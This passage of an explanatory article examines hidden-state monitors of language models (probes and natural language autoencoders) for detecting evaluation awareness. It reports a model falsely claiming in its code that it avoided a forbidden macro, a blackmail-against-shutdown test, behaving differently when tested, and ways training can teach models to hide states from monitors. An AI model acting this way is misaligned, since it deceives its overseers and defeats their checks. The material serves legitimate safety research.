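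These observations count against privileged access, but less against situational awareness. A model that recognises a test from cues in the prompt has learned something about its circumstances and can use it, even if any reader could have noticed the same cues. To show that a quantity is only residue, researchers would also have to show that the model doesn't use it.

For remaining length, an extended version of the missing patching test could distinguish the two readings. After patching the length component, researchers would check when the answer ends, how much the model reports having left when asked, and whether it starts another example. If all three shifted in the expected direction, and random changes of the same size had no such effect, the quantity would be available throughout the network and connected to the model's self-reports, which would favour the building-block reading. If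 none of them shifted, even after researchers had removed every copy of the information they could find, and a second model given the same text predicted the length equally well, the residue reading would be more likely.

If situational awareness builds on self-tracking, training a model to track one quantity should also improve it on related tasks that depend on knowing its own situation. Thompson and colleagues found limited transfer, and another study found that practice at counting words did not by itself help models write to a requested length. Both results count against this prediction, but both studies trained a narrow skill in small models, so transfer might still appear in larger models with broader training.

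## Using these representations to monitor a model

A monitor watches a model and raises an alarm when it detects a particular state or behaviour. Most monitors read only text, such as the model's answers, actions and written reasoning. A monitor that reads hidden states might also catch things the model doesn't write down.

To build a monitor, a developer has to choose a quantity to track and a way to read it, set the signal strength that triggers an alarm, check whether the alarms are correct, and decide what happens after an alarm.

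### Choosing what to monitor

Predictions about some properties are much easier to check than others. Researchers can check a prediction of how many tokens remain by counting them once the answer ends. They can check a prediction of correctness by comparing the answer with a key, which is how they calibrated correctness probes. They have no such key for evaluation awareness, because even the person who wrote a test doesn't know whether the model recognized it as one.

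A monitor of hidden states could be most useful for detecting evaluation awareness, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it suspected a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

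### Choosing a reader

A linear probe is the way to read these representations that takes the least compute, since it needs only one weighted sum per token. But the developer has to decide in advance which property to look for and supply labelled examples of it.

Another option is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give two objections to this. When asked, the model can draw new conclusions from the whole text, but the monitor should detect what the model had concluded while writing. The method also relies on the model to answer honestly.

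Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), translates a hidden state into a paragraph or so of text. Nobody has to specify a quantity first. It uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The target is the model under study, and its weights stay fixed. The researchers record its hidden states at one middle-to-late layer.
2. The verbaliser receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the target's hidden state inserted in place of one token's vector. It writes a description.
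3. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one where the researchers recorded the hidden state. It reads the description, without the original text, and outputs a vector.

If the description captured what was in the hidden state, the rebuilt vector should be close to the original. Training therefore minimises the average squared distance between them:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the hidden state scaled to length 1, z is the description, AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E is the average over many hidden states and descriptions.

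An unmodified copy of the model can't serve as the verbaliser, because it has never received a hidden state from a later layer as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the last word. They fine-tuned the verbaliser to produce these lists from the hidden states, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden states from the lists.

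After this warm start, the verbaliser and reconstructor are trained together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning with a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖², which is higher when its description z leads to a reconstruction AR(z) closer to the original h. A penalty for moving too far from the verbaliser's starting point helps keep the text readable.

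Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average hidden state. If hidden states lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄ and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished NLAs.

The reconstruction misses 20 to 40% of the variation, and its usefulness for monitoring depends on which part is missing. The verbaliser lowers its loss most by mentioning whatever changes the hidden state most, which may be the topic or the language of the text. If a suspicion of being in a test accounted for a thousandth of the variation, the verbaliser could leave it out with almost no increase in the loss. A description that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model had no such suspicion.

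### Invented details

The descriptions also include things that are not in the text. For a prompt about a man grabbing a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a source that does not appear in the passage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be a reliable test of any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

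Readers can check a verbaliser's claims about the text against the text itself, but not its claim that the model suspects a test. The verbaliser is a full language model and might add the suspicion itself. For example, a hidden state might represent only a chemistry question with four lettered options, and the verbaliser might infer that such questions come from benchmarks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less of a risk than with a follow-up question, because the verbaliser gets a single hidden state rather than the whole conversation. A linear probe has less capacity to add information of its own.

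In at least one case, a description identified information that affected what the model did. Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the vectors from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the hidden state at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the hidden state. The behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

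### Setting a threshold

Monitoring a model with descriptions of its hidden states requires a rule for when to flag a transcript. To measure evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the hidden state at each one. Another language model judged whether each description indicated awareness, and the researchers counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

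Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the method indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions such as deleting important files. In the second test, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The rate was under 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

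The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The researchers chose 5% as a rough cut-off because the method also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. That sample is small enough to be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

The any-of-50 rule magnifies small error rates. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, the share of transcripts wrongly flagged would be

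1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If a rule raises an alarm when any of 50 sampled tokens is flagged, and 1 in 100 tokens is flagged wrongly, the chance of a false alarm is about 40%. The rule can also miss real cases. If a suspicion is present at only 1% of tokens, all 50 samples will miss it about 60% of the time.

Something similar may have happened in a test where the model can blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. The NLA detected awareness less often there than the model expressed it in writing. The written suspicion took up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, so a sample of tokens could miss it. But sampling doesn't fully explain the gap, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

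The 26% also depends on what the grader accepts as awareness. The grader counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" but not one that mentioned only an Indian chemistry exam format. Recognising the style of SWE-bench is relevant, but a model that does so may not have concluded that the present conversation is a test. The 26% may therefore include many cases in which the model only recognised a familiar format. Sensitivity to format is also the main weakness of the standard probes.

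### How base rates affect alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the state it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 conversations contain the state. The monitor detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- Of the 100 conversations with the state, it flags 80.
- Of the 9,900 without it, it flags 495.

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are true, or about 14%. In general, if π is the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of true alarms is

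πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

| Setting | Prevalence | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Real use, stricter threshold | 1% | 46% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Test suite | 30% | 80% | 5% | 87% |

The results for the stricter threshold in the second row depend on the assumption that the monitor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each group. This threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses more than half of the real cases. The third row uses the same monitor and threshold as the first, so the results differ only because of prevalence, which means that a monitor that works well on a safety test can still be nearly useless in deployment.

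### Checking a monitor without the right answers

Nobody knows what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran three tests on Opus 4.6. In each, they changed something that ought to affect the belief and checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction.

The first compared evaluations with real use. The second steered the model along a direction built from a prompt that said it was being tested and a matched prompt that did not. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, steering towards testing raised the measure and steering away lowered it.

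For the third, they asked Claude to make the user prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. One chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions respond to signs of testing, but weaker evidence that the model believes the present conversation is a test. The rewritten chemistry question lost its lettered options and formal wording, so a verbaliser that detected only exam format would have passed the same check. Steering along a direction that represents testing could put the concept of a test into the hidden state, and the verbaliser might then mention it whether or not the model had concluded it was being tested. A stricter check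 would keep the format and wording fixed and vary only credible information about who was asking.

The measure also isn't calibrated, as the researchers point out. If it flags 20% of transcripts, that doesn't mean the model suspected a test in 20% of them. A standard correction shows why:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f).

With a false alarm rate of 4%, the 26% on SWE-bench Verified implies a true share of about 29% if the method detects 80% of real cases, and 61% if it detects 40%. Nobody can measure the detection rate without known cases to test on, so the figures are better suited to comparing evaluations than to estimating how often the model is aware.

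### When the written suspicion disappears

Researchers can get around part of this problem with a model organism, a model they train to have a trait so that they can study it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (ICML 2026 workshop), Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when a task looked like an evaluation than when it looked like real use. This difference in behavior is harmless and easy to count.

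The researchers then resampled parts of the model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of being in an evaluation. A gap in the use of type hints between the two settings remained, at 7.0% in their main model, a Nemotron, and 65.3% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicion of being evaluated would have missed this difference in both models.

Linear probes still worked on the responses without any written suspicion, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. Montoya and colleagues had trained these probes only on non-coding examples, so the probes generalized to a new kind of task.

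The model organisms show that the behaviour can continue after the model stops putting it into words. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary models, because the researchers trained the organisms to behave this way. These probes, like others for evaluation awareness, may also be detecting cues typical of tests.

An AUROC of 0.81 is also modest for a monitor. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a monitor with this AUROC would detect about 34% of cases at a false alarm rate of 5%. At a prevalence of 1%, only about 6% of its alarms would be true. Matching the monitor in the first row of the table would require an AUROC of about 0.96.

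### Audit scores for recent Claude models

Anthropic now uses hidden-state readings in the audits it runs before releasing a model. For each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, an investigator with interpretability tools examines the model's internals, and a judge model gives a score from 1 to 10. cheema compares the share of transcripts with an evaluation-awareness score of 6 or higher:

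| Model | Scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A score of 1 means the investigator found no sign of the state. Scores from 2 to 5 mean either that the evidence is weak or that the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or higher mean the readings connect the state to a specific choice or action.

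The share of transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 suspected a test could therefore be higher than 43%, because a clear suspicion with no apparent effect would score 5 or less. The figure also doesn't show how often suspicion made the model behave better or worse, because the judge decides from the readings whether a choice was connected to the awareness, and nobody removes the awareness to see whether the choice changes. All the transcripts come from an audit, so the figure doesn't show how often the same procedure would give a 6 in real use.

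An earlier figure for Claude Mythos Preview used a different measure. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, internal analysis indicated in about 29% of transcripts that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Considering a possibility is a weaker criterion than acting on it, so the rise from 29% to 43% can't be read as a trend. Even with the same measure, comparisons between models would be uncertain, because the tools might read one model's hidden states better than another's.

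In criticising Anthropic for not estimating how awareness of being tested affected Mythos 5.2's behaviour, cheema distinguishes this awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. An invariant model could recognise every test without making the results misleading, while a model that recognised only a few could mislead its developers by hiding its worst behaviour in those few.

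A developer could estimate the effect by running the audit twice, once normally and once with the awareness suppressed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of normal runs. If the rate is still 2% with awareness suppressed, the awareness has little effect on that behaviour. If it rises to 6%, the ordinary audit has understated the problem by a factor of three.

Steering a model's evaluation awareness could make its behaviour more or less safe. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that injecting it reduced that behaviour. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* steered several open reasoning models and found a significant effect on safety behaviour that differed from model to model. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, steering Llama towards evaluation awareness made it comply with more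 harmful requests. Because steering can also change a model's caution directly, a developer would need to check that the same intervention has little effect on behaviour where awareness of a test shouldn't matter.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

### Deciding what an alarm triggers

How accurate a monitor's alarms need to be depends on what they trigger. A monitor whose alarms are correct 14% of the time is unacceptable if each alarm blocks a user's request, but it may be worth having if each alarm sends a transcript to a second reader, who would then review 575 conversations instead of 10,000 and still see most of the real cases.

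NLAs take too much compute to be the first stage of monitoring. They generate about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing every token would mean generating roughly 500 times as much text as the target model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and Anthropic says the same of large-scale monitoring during training. A probe that takes little compute could instead run on the whole transcript, and an NLA could then describe only the flagged passages.

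Suppose the NLA confirms 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. Of the 575 alarms, 72 true and about 50 false ones remain, so the share of true alarms rises from 14% to 59%. The gain will be smaller if the two readers make the same mistakes, as they easily could on a conversation about designing evaluations.

In a safety test, an alarm might lead the developer to give the result less weight or to rerun the test with a more realistic prompt. An alarm can also lead the developer to investigate the cause. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. For one reply in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained an obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left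 the answer in the original language.

In that case, the descriptions supplied the hypothesis and the training data confirmed it. But investigations often fail. In one exercise, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive behind the odd habits of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

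### Moving to new data

A monitor will be used on conversations unlike those used to build it. Length probes transferred unevenly between datasets, but Montoya and colleagues' probes trained on other tasks also worked on coding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model, but did not study this carefully.

A monitor can have the same AUROC on new data and still fail, because AUROC depends only on how it ranks the cases. Suppose the new conversations are more formal, and this raises every score by one standard deviation. The ranking doesn't change, but more conversations now cross the old threshold. For the monitor in the first row of the base-rate table, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%, and fewer than 4% of its alarms are true.

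A developer can partly guard against this by running the monitor on recent real conversations and resetting the threshold to keep the number of alarms manageable. But the developer still won't know how many real cases the monitor now misses. To estimate that, they could add conversations in which someone has deliberately produced the state, for instance by telling the model that it is being tested. These planted cases will probably be easier to detect than natural ones.

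### Training on the signal

Training a model to avoid setting off the monitor creates a more serious problem. The model can earn the reward by stopping the monitored behaviour, or by continuing it in a way the monitor doesn't detect.

The same could happen with a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40% of its tasks and mentions all of them in its reasoning. Training then penalises those mentions. If the model ends up mentioning shortcuts in 10% of tasks and taking them without mentioning them in another 25%, the monitor will show shortcuts falling from 40% of tasks to 10%, although the true rate has fallen only to 35%.

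Hidden states may respond differently from text because they are part of the model's computation. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still do the computation behind it, but removing the information from a hidden state could also remove the behaviour.

But training can move the information to where the probe doesn't read it. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two numbers, and the model represents a suspicion that it is being tested as (3, 0). If training penalises the probe's score, the model could learn to store the same suspicion as (0, 3). The probe would then read 0, while later layers could learn to read the second number. An NLA might fail for a similar reason, since its verbaliser learned to interpret the old hidden states. Training a new NLA on the changed model might recover the information.

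Developers can apply this pressure without putting the monitor in the reward. If they train 20 versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms, they may select the version whose hidden states the monitor reads least accurately. The pressure is weaker than training directly against the monitor, but it grows with every round of selection.

When a monitor raises an alarm during training, correcting the grader is safer than penalising the hidden states that triggered the alarm. For example, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. The NLA's descriptions of this transcript referred to misleading a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. Penalising hidden states that produce such descriptions might only teach the model to represent the trick differently. Making the grader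 check the code for macros removes the reward for the trick without training the model to evade the monitor.
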